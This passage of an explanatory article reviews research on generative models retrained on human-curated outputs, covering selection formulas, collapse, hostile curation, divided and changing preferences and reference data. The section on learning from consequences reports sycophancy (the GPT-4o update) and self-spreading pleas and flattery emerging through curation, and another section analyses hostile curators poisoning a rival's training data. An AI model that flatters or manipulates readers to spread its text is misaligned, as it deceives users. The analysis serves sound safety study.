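One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the formula gives 0.9 bits for the best of four and 8.6 bits for the best of 1,024. This measures how far a choice can move the next model, and it is always somewhat less than log₂ n (2 and 10 bits here), which measures how many different choices the person could have made.

Ties and errors reduce the shift further. In the forum example with pairs, the first round moves the distribution by about 0.03 bits, roughly a tenth of what a perfect choice between two could achieve. Each pick therefore provides very little information, and the loop depends on many of them.

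Selection can be much stronger when people choose among passages as a text is written than when they choose among finished texts. The post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* is one example; its author says that GPT-4 wrote most of it while a person chose among continuations in Loom, a tool that displays them as a branching tree. Picking the best of four versions for each of 20 paragraphs can shift the result by up to 18 bits, while picking the best of four finished posts can shift it by at most 0.9 bits. Readers can't tell from the final page which kind of selection took place.

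### What selection cannot supply

Because the reweighting formula multiplies p_t(x) by a weight, an output that the model never produces stays at probability zero, however much people would have liked it. A very rare output takes time to become common, because one round can raise its probability by at most a factor of K. With groups of four, an output that starts at one in a million cannot exceed 26% after nine rounds, even if people always pick it when they see it.

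Large groups make a great difference here. If an old model solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts, a group of 1,024 attempts has a 63% chance of containing at least one correct solution. If a person recognises the solution whenever it appears, 63% of the picks are correct, and a model that imitates them solves the problem more often than not, where the old model almost never did. That supports Gwern's claim that selection can turn luck into ability. But someone has to read up to 1,024 attempts, which few forum members will do for a single post.

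The theory treats every output as a separate item, but a real language model can generalise from the outputs people selected. It may learn from many selected commands that a deletion should include a condition, and could then write a safe command for a program that none of them mentioned. The formula leaves out this kind of learning, so it probably understates what selection can achieve in practice. It also leaves out the damage selection can do when the selected outputs share a bad habit.

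Voting and reposting can only select from existing text, but human corrections don't have this limit. When a forum member writes out the missing condition, the correction adds text that the model may have had no chance of producing.

### Experiments with generated pictures

Ferbach and colleagues tested their results on artificial data and small images, using a formula or a trained classifier instead of human judges. In one experiment, the original data formed eight clusters of points, and the reward favoured points near one of them. After five rounds of retraining on selected points alone, the model produced only points from that cluster. When real data made up half of each round's training set, all the clusters remained, but the favoured one became denser.

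For the pictures, they used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and ships. They trained an image generator on its 50,000 training pictures. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 new pictures, a program selected 2,500 of them by the Bradley-Terry rule, and the generator trained on that selection. The reward came from a classifier that labelled 92% of test pictures correctly.

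The first reward was the classifier's estimate of how likely a picture was to show an airplane. Over ten rounds, the average reward rose steadily and airplanes displaced the other nine classes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports the same pattern in a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, where airplanes were again the most preferred class.

The second reward, the classifier's confidence in its best guess, is more relevant to the web because it had no explicit preference for any class built in. A person might choose it as a rough measure of how clear a picture is. The average reward rose as expected, but the classes became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some than others, and selection amplified the difference in each round. Three independent runs gave similar results.

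People who vote for clarity could introduce the same kind of bias. If answers about one programming language are easier to follow than answers about another, voting for the clear answers also favours the first language, and the second language's share can shrink even if no voter dislikes it.

The quality of the pictures didn't seem to suffer. Precision, which measures how many generated pictures resemble real ones, increased in all the CIFAR-10 experiments. The overall distance between generated and real pictures grew considerably in the runs without real data, but Ferbach and colleagues attribute this mostly to the unequal classes.

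In a third experiment, real photographs made up two-thirds of each round's data. The classes stayed roughly equal in size, while the average reward rose at first and then levelled off. The program kept one picture in 20. If it chose each one from a separate group of 20, the theoretical guarantee would require more than 95% real data, so the loop was stable with much less real data than the proof requires.

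### How accurate a selector must be

So far, the reward has stood for whatever people choose. Whether the loop produces correct answers depends on how well the selector can recognise them. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) derives an exact requirement for questions with two possible answers.

Let p be the share of a model's answers that are wrong, φ the chance that the selector keeps a correct answer, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. The next model trains on unlimited data of this kind. It learns to answer perfectly if p is below

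p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ),

and learns exactly the wrong answers if p is above it. The change is abrupt because, at this point, correct answers make up exactly half of what the selector keeps. On either side, a model with enough data learns whatever the majority of its examples teach.

| Selector | Keeps correct answers | Keeps wrong answers | Highest error rate it can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% |
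| Forum voters in the earlier example | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| No selection | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Voters who prefer wrong answers | 20% | 60% | 25% |

The earlier forum had 80% wrong answers, just over its voters' limit of 75%. If all the wrong answers were the same, a model that always gave its most common answer would still be wrong every time after one round. If the wrong answers were scattered, the same votes would put the correct answer ahead. So voters can correct many different mistakes more easily than one that everybody makes.

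To see how this works in practice, Feng and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices. Eigenvalues are numbers that a program can check precisely. After 200,000 examples, the model's first answer was within 1% of the correct one for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices, but the model could not reliably identify it. The candidate it gave the highest probability was that accurate for only 19.2% of matrices.

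The researchers then trained new models on up to 10 million of its answers. Without selection, the new model was worse than the original even with 10 million examples. With a perfect selector, accuracy nearly doubled. They also tried selectors that kept every correct answer and some of the wrong ones. With 10 million examples, the new model began to beat the original at a p* of about 0.65, where the selector still kept more than half of the wrong answers.

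The paper describes this value as close to the original model's error rate, but that rate was about 80%. The selector therefore didn't need to be as accurate as the formula suggests. By the same figures, only about a third of the answers it kept were correct. One likely reason a less accurate selector was enough is that an eigenvalue can be wrong in many ways, whereas the theory allows only one wrong answer. Beating the old model is also easier than answering perfectly.

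Feng and colleagues got a less expected result with news summaries. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a Meta language model, on an eighth of a collection of articles with professional summaries, and had it summarise all the articles. They selected from these summaries in three ways and trained new models on the selections.

- Selection by similarity to the professional summaries worked best. Training on the top eighth even beat training on the whole collection of professional summaries.
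- Selection by the original model, which kept the summaries it found most probable, also produced a better model than the original.
- Selection by Llama 3, a newer model that wrote better summaries, worked about as well as random selection.

Being better at a task does not necessarily make a person or model a better judge of other people's work. But the first result depends on professional summaries that the web would not supply, and the researchers used the same measure of word overlap to select summaries and to grade the new models. The second result doesn't show that a model can improve entirely by itself, because the model chose from a larger set of human-written articles than it had trained on.

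### What happens when the selection is repeated

Feng and colleagues studied a single round of retraining. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied repeated rounds in which a selector accepts only outputs close enough to what it believes. They proved that a regression model trained this way, with growing amounts of data, eventually converges to the selector's belief. A stricter selector speeds up the convergence but does not change the result.

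Suppose the correct value is 10, the selector believes it is 11, and the first model estimates 7. Repeated selection moves the estimate towards 11. The error falls from 3 to nearly nothing as the estimate passes 10, then grows to 1, which is still an improvement. If the first model had estimated 9.5, the same selector would have doubled the error from 0.5 to 1. In the long run, repeated selection helps only if the selector's belief is closer to the truth than the first model's estimate.

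Human reactions may not keep improving models. Readers who knew more than an early chatbot could correct it, but a later model may know more than most of the people who vote on its answers. Their votes could then pull the model back towards common misconceptions, unless they can check its answers, for example by running the code it writes.

Yi and colleagues trained a generator on only 500 pictures of handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own outputs. A selector trained on 60,000 real pictures kept the most realistic 10% of its outputs for each digit. On a measure of distance from real pictures, where lower is better, the best retrained generator scored 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000. Without selection, the pictures became much worse. Selectors trained on fewer real pictures brought smaller gains, and with the weakest ones the generator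 stopped improving early or got worse.

The improvement came partly from the selector, which had seen 60,000 real pictures and passed on some of that information through its choices. The selector also rejected unusual digits more often than typical ones, which limited the generator's variety. Like the selector, forum readers who have used a database for years can pass on some of their experience through votes, even if they never write an answer.

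Yi and colleagues also tested a small language model on news summaries. Over 15 rounds of retraining, selecting outputs by their similarity to human summaries raised the model's score at first and then kept it steady. Without selection, the score fluctuated around its starting value. So retraining without selection doesn't always make a model visibly worse, at least within 15 rounds.

### When several models share the same web

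These results describe one model that learns from its own outputs, but web pages come from many models. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* reports that, with many models, more human selection can make a model less popular with its own users, even when their preferences stay the same.

A simple case with two models shows how this can happen. Suppose people select a text model's captions for liveliness, which makes its captions one unit livelier but also one unit less detailed. An image model trains on those captions and loses detail too. The text model then trains on captions for the poorer images, and each unit of lost detail makes its captions two units less lively, so the direct gain of one unit of liveliness becomes a net loss of one.

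The paper's numerical example of such a loss is weak because repeated retraining would move its two models away from the stable point that the calculation assumes. The captions case does not have this problem, and one of the paper's simulations found a related effect in a stable system. In that simulation, more selection for one model helped both when they influenced each other only slightly, but helped the first and harmed the second when the influence was strong. In both theory and simulation, the outcome depends on how the models are connected, and nobody has measured those connections for the web.

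### Learning from the consequences of what a model wrote

Selection also changes what pretraining rewards. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls pretraining on human text "consequence-blind" because the text already exists when training starts and nothing the model writes can change it. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for influencing readers, making later text easier to predict or improving its own chances of survival. The model may still describe people who seek power or deceive others, because such people appear in the text, but training doesn't reward it for doing those things itself.

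This no longer fully holds when the training text includes outputs of earlier models, because whether an output reaches the next training set then depends partly on how it affected its readers. In the reweighting formula, r(x) covers anything that makes people post, keep or spread a text, including its effects on them. A helpful answer gains weight because it solved someone's problem, but flattery, outrage and requests to share also gain weight if they get people to post, keep or spread the text.

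Suppose that one output in 1,000 ends with a plea to repost it, and that people are three times as likely to spread outputs that do. With large groups, such pleas appear in 42% of outputs after six rounds. Each model only imitates the text it is trained on and needs no goal of spreading its own. The pleas become more common because the selection between rounds favours them, much as natural selection favours traits that help an organism reproduce.

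Preference training already puts this pressure on models by rewarding them for their effects on people. But developers choose that reward, can inspect it and can stop when the results are bad, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update. In pretraining on a curated web, the reward comes from millions of separate decisions about what to post and share. A developer may not notice it, particularly if the finished model seems to write the way people do online.

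When each model trains on its predecessors' outputs, a tendency that helps text spread can strengthen itself. Human writing has arguably always been under similar pressure, since people copy texts that persuade or entertain, and a model trained on those texts learns persuasive habits. But those texts survived because of what their writers wrote, so their success did not depend on the model's own tendencies.

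The strength of this effect is unknown. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* includes no experiment on it and describes the consequences as unclear in both theory and practice. The speed of the loop probably matters a lot. A round of web pretraining takes months, and much of the text in it still comes from people. A commenter on the post warns that cheap fine-tuning could return a model's outputs to its training much sooner.

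The post discusses two remedies. Developers could exclude machine-written text, but detectors miss some of the newest models' outputs. They could also add machine-written text that shows how a model ought to behave, so that later models learn to expect such behaviour of themselves. Even then, according to the post, a model might conclude that it differs from the models in its training text and act differently.

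## When preferences are noisy, manipulated, divided or changing

So far, we have assumed that everyone who chooses among a model's outputs has the same taste, and that this taste never changes. Real readers choose carelessly, disagree, change their minds and sometimes take money to mislead. Careless choices mostly slow the training loop, but the other problems can change its end result.

### Careless choices and shared bias

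In the earlier forum, 20% of a model's drafts are good, and people choose a good draft over a bad one three times out of four. Choosing between two drafts raises the share of good answers to 28% in one round, a gain of 8 points. If half of the choices are random, the gain falls to 4 points, because a random pick is good only 20% of the time.

If a share φ of the choices is random, the gain from any given mix is 1 − φ times what careful choices would achieve, but its direction stays the same. Pairs reached 62% good answers in four rounds with careful choices, and they reach 64% in eight rounds when half of the choices are random.

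In the first round, random choices have the same effect as an equal amount of reference data. With large groups, either one limits the rise to 31% when it makes up half of the training text. In later rounds, reference data keep bringing back the original answers and hold the share at 46%, whereas random choices reproduce the answers of the newest model, which has already improved. Noise therefore doesn't lower the level the loop eventually reaches if samples are large.

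In a finite sample, rare content can vanish by chance, and weaker selection protects it less. A subject with one answer in 1,000 had a 5% chance of vanishing in the first round when its answers had three times the usual weight. That chance rises to 14% if half of the choices are random.

A shared bias is more dangerous because it pushes the same way every time. Suppose readers cannot tell right from wrong on some subject but like a confident tone. Confident wrong answers start at 10% and have a weight of 1.5. All other answers, including the 20% that are correct, have a weight of 1. With large groups, the share of confident wrong answers after five rounds is

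0.1 · 1.5⁵ / (0.1 · 1.5⁵ + 0.9) ≈ 46%,

and correct answers have fallen to 12%. The first round only moves the confident wrong answers from 10% to 14%, which a developer could easily overlook.

Confident wrong answers come to dominate here only because no other kind of answer has a higher weight. If readers also recognised correct answers and gave them a weight of 3, the share of confident wrong answers would rise very slightly in the first round, then shrink to under 2% by the fifth. Readers can therefore have many biases without ruining the training loop, as long as they like correct answers best.

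### Hostile choices

A company might hire people to pick a competitor's worst outputs, so that the competitor's next model learns from them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* analyses this scenario. In its model, a share φ of the choices follows a hostile reward s instead of the honest reward r. With large groups, the next model is

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · [(1 − φ) · e^{r(x)} / E[e^r] + φ · e^{s(x)} / E[e^s]].

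Write w for the honest weight e^r and v for the hostile weight e^s. The average honest weight then changes in each round by

(1 − φ) · Var(w) / E[w] + φ · Cov(w, v) / E[v].

The first term is the usual gain, reduced because fewer people choose honestly. The second depends on the covariance, which is positive if the hostile group tends to pick outputs that honest users like, and negative if it tends to pick outputs that honest users dislike. If the group chooses at random, the covariance is zero, which gives the earlier result for noise. The paper proves upper and lower bounds of this form for groups of any size.

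A positive covariance is possible even when the manipulators care only about themselves. For example, a seller might promote good answers that mention its product. The paper concludes that the model still approaches the highest honest reward in such cases, but this depends on the covariance staying positive. Once the bad answers are gone, people choose between good answers with and without the advertisement. If honest readers find the advertisement annoying, the covariance turns negative.

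With a negative covariance, the result depends on φ, the share of choices that are hostile. If the hostile group prefers bad answers to good ones by three to one, the reverse of honest readers, the share of good answers settles at (3 − 4φ)/2, limited to between 0 and 100%.

| Share of hostile choices | Long-run share of good answers |
|---|---|
| 25% or less | 100% |
| 40% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 65% | 20% |
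| 75% or more | 0% |

In this example, a small hostile minority therefore slows the improvement but cannot stop it. But φ is the share of choices about the content in question, not the share of all users. A tiny fraction of a forum's users could still make most of the choices on a subject that few people read about.

The plain-language summary of *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* reports that small, targeted manipulations gradually misdirected models in the paper's experiments. The experiments used datasets to test an imagined scenario in which companies sabotage one another's models, so the results are not evidence that companies do this.

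Reference data limit the damage but do not undo it. With 80% hostile choices, good answers disappear if the model trains only on selected outputs. If half of each round's data are reference data with 20% good answers, the share of good answers settles at 16%, which is still worse than training on the reference data alone. This is consistent with the paper's general result that adding real data is not a sufficient defence when the covariance is negative.

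### Two groups with different tastes

Readers can also disagree without anyone being hostile. For example, some want a short answer they can paste, and others want an explanation. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, studied a loop in which each choice follows one preference with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The formula is the same as for hostile choices, and the only difference is that neither group counts as wrong.

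Suppose a share q of the people choosing between drafts prefer terse answers and the rest prefer another style. If the two preferences are far enough apart, the model provably keeps producing both groups' favourites, in shares close to q and 1 − q. Someone who likes terse answers will nearly always find one in a large group of drafts, even if terse drafts are rare. Terse answers therefore make up about a share q of the next training set, whatever their share was before.

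This stops working so neatly when the preferences overlap. Let κ be the weight that each group gives to the other group's favourites, divided by the weight it gives to its own. If the model writes only these two kinds of answer, the first kind settles at

(q − (1 − q)κ) / (1 − κ),

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. Falahati and colleagues give a range instead, from (q − κ)/(1 − κ) to q/(1 − κ), because their theorem also allows variation within each kind. The table shows the exact result when 60% of the choices come from readers who like terse answers.

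| How strongly each group prefers its own kind | Long-run share of terse answers |
|---|---|
| Overwhelmingly | 60% |
| Ten to one | 62% |
| Three to one | 70% |
| Two to one | 80% |
| 1.5 to one or less | 100% |

Mild disagreement protects diversity less than strong disagreement does. People with mild preferences often pick the other kind of answer because it is common, which helps whichever kind is already ahead. If each group prefers its own kind by only 1.5 to one, 40% of readers eventually lose the answers they like best.

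Overlap can also favour a compromise. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and each gives its own favourites a weight of 3 and the other group's a weight of 1. Medium-length answers take over completely if both groups give them a weight above 2, and disappear if the weight is below 2. In an artificial experiment with points on a plane, Falahati and colleagues moved the two groups' ideal points closer together, and at a distance of about 2 the model switched from producing two separate clusters to producing a single one between them. Losing the two extremes is not necessarily bad, since a medium-length answer may suit nearly everyone.

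When there is no overlap, the researchers describe the result as a weighted Nash bargaining solution. This rule for dividing gains picks the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains, each raised to the power of that party's weight. If a share α of the outputs suits the first group, whose weight is q, the gains are proportional to α and 1 − α, and the product α^q · (1 − α)^{1−q} is highest at α = q.

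They present this as a fair compromise, but q only measures how often each group chooses, so people who rarely post or vote have little influence on it. The rule also rewards mistaken preferences. If 70% of choices favour code that merely runs and 30% favour code that is also secure, a model that matches those proportions writes insecure code most of the time.

Their experiments with pictures were less encouraging for minorities than the theorem. They used the same CIFAR-10 setup as Ferbach and colleagues, with 25 rounds of retraining and a classifier in place of people. Each preference favoured one class of picture. The table converts entropy, their measure of variety, into the number of equally common classes that would have the same entropy.

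| Share of choices made by the smaller group | Effective number of classes if shares matched choices | Effective number of classes measured |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.0 |

When the smaller group made 30% of the choices, its favourite class made up less than 1% of the pictures. Imperfect retraining or small samples may explain this, because the shares followed q closely in the artificial experiment. The theory also predicts that everything outside the favourites disappears, but at 40% or 50%, some pictures from other classes still remained after 25 rounds.

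More groups preserved more variety. As the number of equally influential preferences rose from one to five, the effective number of classes rose from 1.0 to 5.4, and FID, a measure of distance from real pictures, fell from 100 to 36. The researchers then replaced the classes with three learned scorers of picture quality. FID was between 60 and 72 with one scorer, between 52 and 58 with two, and about 44 with all three.

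They also retrained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, for 30 rounds on its own answers. One preference model scored the answers for helpfulness and another scored them for safety. Selecting for helpfulness alone made the answers less safe, and selecting for safety alone made them less helpful. When both scorers were used equally, the model stayed competitive on both measures. About 60% of the word pairs in its answers were distinct, compared with 47% to 49% under either scorer alone. This experiment is the closest to how developers train chatbots, although models rather than people scored the answers and each round produced only 500 of them.

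Some disagreement is noise. According to Falahati and colleagues, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) studied people who share one underlying preference but deviate from it at random. The model settles around a single favourite instead of two. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* summarises their result as convergence and stability when each round also includes reference data. A developer who sees readers disagree therefore needs to know whether the same people disagree in the same way each time, because inconsistent disagreement will not preserve variety.

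### Models that learn from each other

The users of one model can influence another model if the second trains on the first's outputs. For example, news organisations with different political audiences may use AI tools to write and summarise articles, and each tool may later train on articles from the others. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* uses this case to explain how more human selection can work against the people who do it.

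Suppose the users of one image generator like warm colours and the users of another like cool colours. A selected warm picture counts as +1, a selected cool one as −1 and an ordinary photograph as 0. If 30% of the selected pictures that the first model trains on come from the second model, the selected pictures average +0.4, so adding more of this mix makes the first model warmer. If 60% come from the second model, the average is −0.2, and adding more makes the first model cooler, which its users like less, even though every user chose the pictures they liked.

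The paper tests this with two generators trained on CIFAR-10, one for a group that prefers warm colors and one for a group that prefers cool colors, using a formula based on hue to represent each group's taste. At first, each model trained on 4,000 real pictures and 4,000 selected ones per round. The warm model then received another 2,000 selected pictures, and the paper compares the results after 54 rounds. The extra pictures raised the warm model's reward when at most 30% of its generated training data came from the cool model. When the share was larger, they lowered the warm model's reward and raised the cool model's.

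When both models depended heavily on each other, neither produced many pictures that its users liked. Extra selection made little difference because users had few good pictures to choose from.

Adding 2,000 selected pictures also lowered the share of real pictures from 50% to 40%, which may explain some of the effect. The colour preferences were also extreme, and some models ended up producing almost monochrome pictures. The researchers call the experiments stress tests and existence proofs, which is fair because they show that more human selection doesn't always help, but not how often it does harm.

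A second experiment used two small language models with half a billion parameters each, one for summarising long articles and one for paraphrasing short texts. Each trained only on the other's data. Their scores on their own tasks hardly changed, but each scored better on the other model's kind of text. A developer who tested only the original task would have missed this improvement.

The paper proves that the two models settle into a single stable state if both are trained on enough real data. The distance between their final rewards and those of models trained only on real data grows at most in proportion to the share of generated data. The colour experiment shows that a stable state can still leave users unsatisfied. The proof also assumes that training has a single best solution and that the loss rises steeply around it, an assumption that does not generally hold for neural networks.

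### Preferences that follow the model

People may come to like what they see often. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* cites an experiment in which biased AI writing assistants shifted users' opinions on the subject they were writing about. Its formal model describes each output by a list of features φ(x) and describes people's taste by a list of weights u_t for those features. The reward for an output is higher the better its features match these weights. After each round, the weights move part of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs:

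u_{t+1} = (1 − β) · u_t + β · E[φ(x)].

The number β sets how quickly taste changes. A second number, τ, multiplies the reward and sets how sharply people choose.

Suppose a model writes 55% terse answers and 45% thorough ones. Readers have no preference at first, but their taste moves a fifth of the way towards the current mix in each round, and τ is 1. With large groups and no reference data, terse answers make up 78% after ten rounds and 97% after fifteen. If the model had started with 45% terse answers, thorough answers would have won by the same margin. Readers at the end would sincerely say they prefer what they get, even though the result comes from a small chance imbalance in the first model's outputs.

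The paper proves that such a lead locks in, but only for a late stage of the process. For outputs that share no features, the proof requires that one kind already make up more than seven-eighths of the total and that people's taste be close to that kind. In the forum example, a much smaller lead also locks in.

In the paper's main experiment, an image generator trained on CIFAR-10 went through 20 rounds. The share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% when users initially liked airplanes, and cats similarly came to dominate the outputs when users initially liked cats. But β was 0.01, so users' taste could move at most 18% of the way towards the model's outputs over the 20 rounds. A fixed taste for airplanes or cats would have given nearly the same result, so the experiment is weak evidence about changing preferences.

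With 90% reference data, all ten classes stayed close to equally common from either starting point, mostly because the reference data diluted the effect of preferences. By the paper's formula, even a permanent preference for airplanes would raise their share to only about 19% under those conditions.

The researchers also ran a text version, training GPT-2 on AG News, which contains 127,600 news texts about world affairs, sport, business, and science and technology. Another language model, BERT, sorted the outputs into these four subjects, and its classifications served as the features. The researchers present the results as further support for their theory. With only four categories, such a test can show whether sports stories crowd out business news, but not whether accuracy or tone changes.

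The model also assumes that familiarity makes people like something more. But readers can also tire of a style, and many already mock phrases they associate with chatbots. If people turn against whatever becomes common, changing preferences would protect variety instead of reducing it.

### How much reference data each case needs

In the forum example, reference data with equal numbers of terse and thorough answers can prevent the lock-in. If reference data makes up 20% of each round's data, terse answers still settle at either 81% or 19%, depending on which kind was ahead at the start. If it makes up more than a third, the two kinds always end up equally common. Sharper choices raise this threshold, from a third when τ is 1 to 71% when τ is 5.

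The general proof requires far more reference data, over five-sixths even when people hardly discriminate between outputs. With τ = 1 it requires more than 99.7%, and with τ = 5, the value used in the experiment, it allows less than one selected output in ten billion. The experiments used between 10% and 67% selected outputs and still looked stable when that share was low. The proof establishes that enough reference data will always produce a single outcome, but its thresholds don't indicate how much a developer should use.

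The different cases ask for different things:

| Case | What the proofs ask of reference data | What this achieves |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed preference | Selected outputs make up less than 1/K of each round | The model stays within a fixed distance of the reference data |
| Hostile choices | No amount is sufficient alone if hostile and honest tastes conflict | Less damage |
| Two well-separated preferences | None | Both groups' favourites survive, but other content disappears |
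| Two interacting models | Enough in both models to pass a threshold | One stable state, which users may not like |
| Changing preferences | More than five-sixths, and usually far more | One outcome from any starting point |

Reference data also limit the effect of a shared bias. The confident wrong answers that reached 46% in five rounds would settle at about 16% if half of each round's data came from the original mix. But reference data limit good answers in the same way, so the less a developer trusts readers' choices, the more reference data it should want.

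Choosing the reference data carefully can reduce this cost. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* describes a method that takes a list of things to protect and a price for collecting each. In one test, frogs, horses, ships and trucks each had to make up at least 8% of the generated pictures, and the researchers priced these four classes at 25 to 30 times the cheapest ones.

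| Reference data | Share of each round's data | Smallest share among the four classes after 20 rounds | Collection cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten classes equally | 50% | 5.9% | 41,000 |
| All ten classes equally | 80% | 9.7% | 65,600 |
| Chosen by the method | 33% | 8.4% | 44,043 |

The method met the target at two-thirds of the cost of the only other mixture that did. It assumes the worst case, in which people never pick a protected class, so the reference data must supply each protected class's full 8%. Because the reference data makes up a third of the training data, each protected class needs about 24% of the reference data, and the four together take up nearly all of it. At least five of the other six classes get no reference pictures.

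That is a serious drawback for text, because nobody can list every obscure program, dialect and minority view that a language model should keep. A large archive of old web pages protects them less efficiently, but it also covers subjects that nobody thought to list.

### From small models to the web

In these experiments with pictures and text, programs made the choices. A hue formula or a classifier applies the same rule thousands of times, even after all the outputs have become alike. People would probably be noisier, and their choices might change as they got bored or learned. They might also object well before 95% of the pictures showed airplanes.

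As with a single fixed preference, the theory assumes that each new model reproduces its training data exactly. It leaves out generalisation, which could spread both good and bad behaviour faster than the formulas predict.

Effects that appear after 20 rounds of training would take ten years to emerge if developers pretrained a new model on fresh web text twice a year. A company that updates a chatbot every few weeks on its users' reactions could go through 20 rounds in about a year, so lock-in is a more immediate danger for chatbots than for pretraining. Even a single round can go wrong, as happened with the GPT-4o update.

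The directions of the effects are more reliable than their sizes. Random choices favour no particular output, and a shared taste compounds, whatever the model's size. The thresholds, such as a quarter of choices being hostile or a third of the data being reference data, depend on how strongly people prefer one output to another. Researchers could estimate the strength of these preferences by showing people several outputs from the same model and recording which ones they post. Repeating this with the same people over successive models would also show whether their tastes change with the models, which none of these experiments could test.
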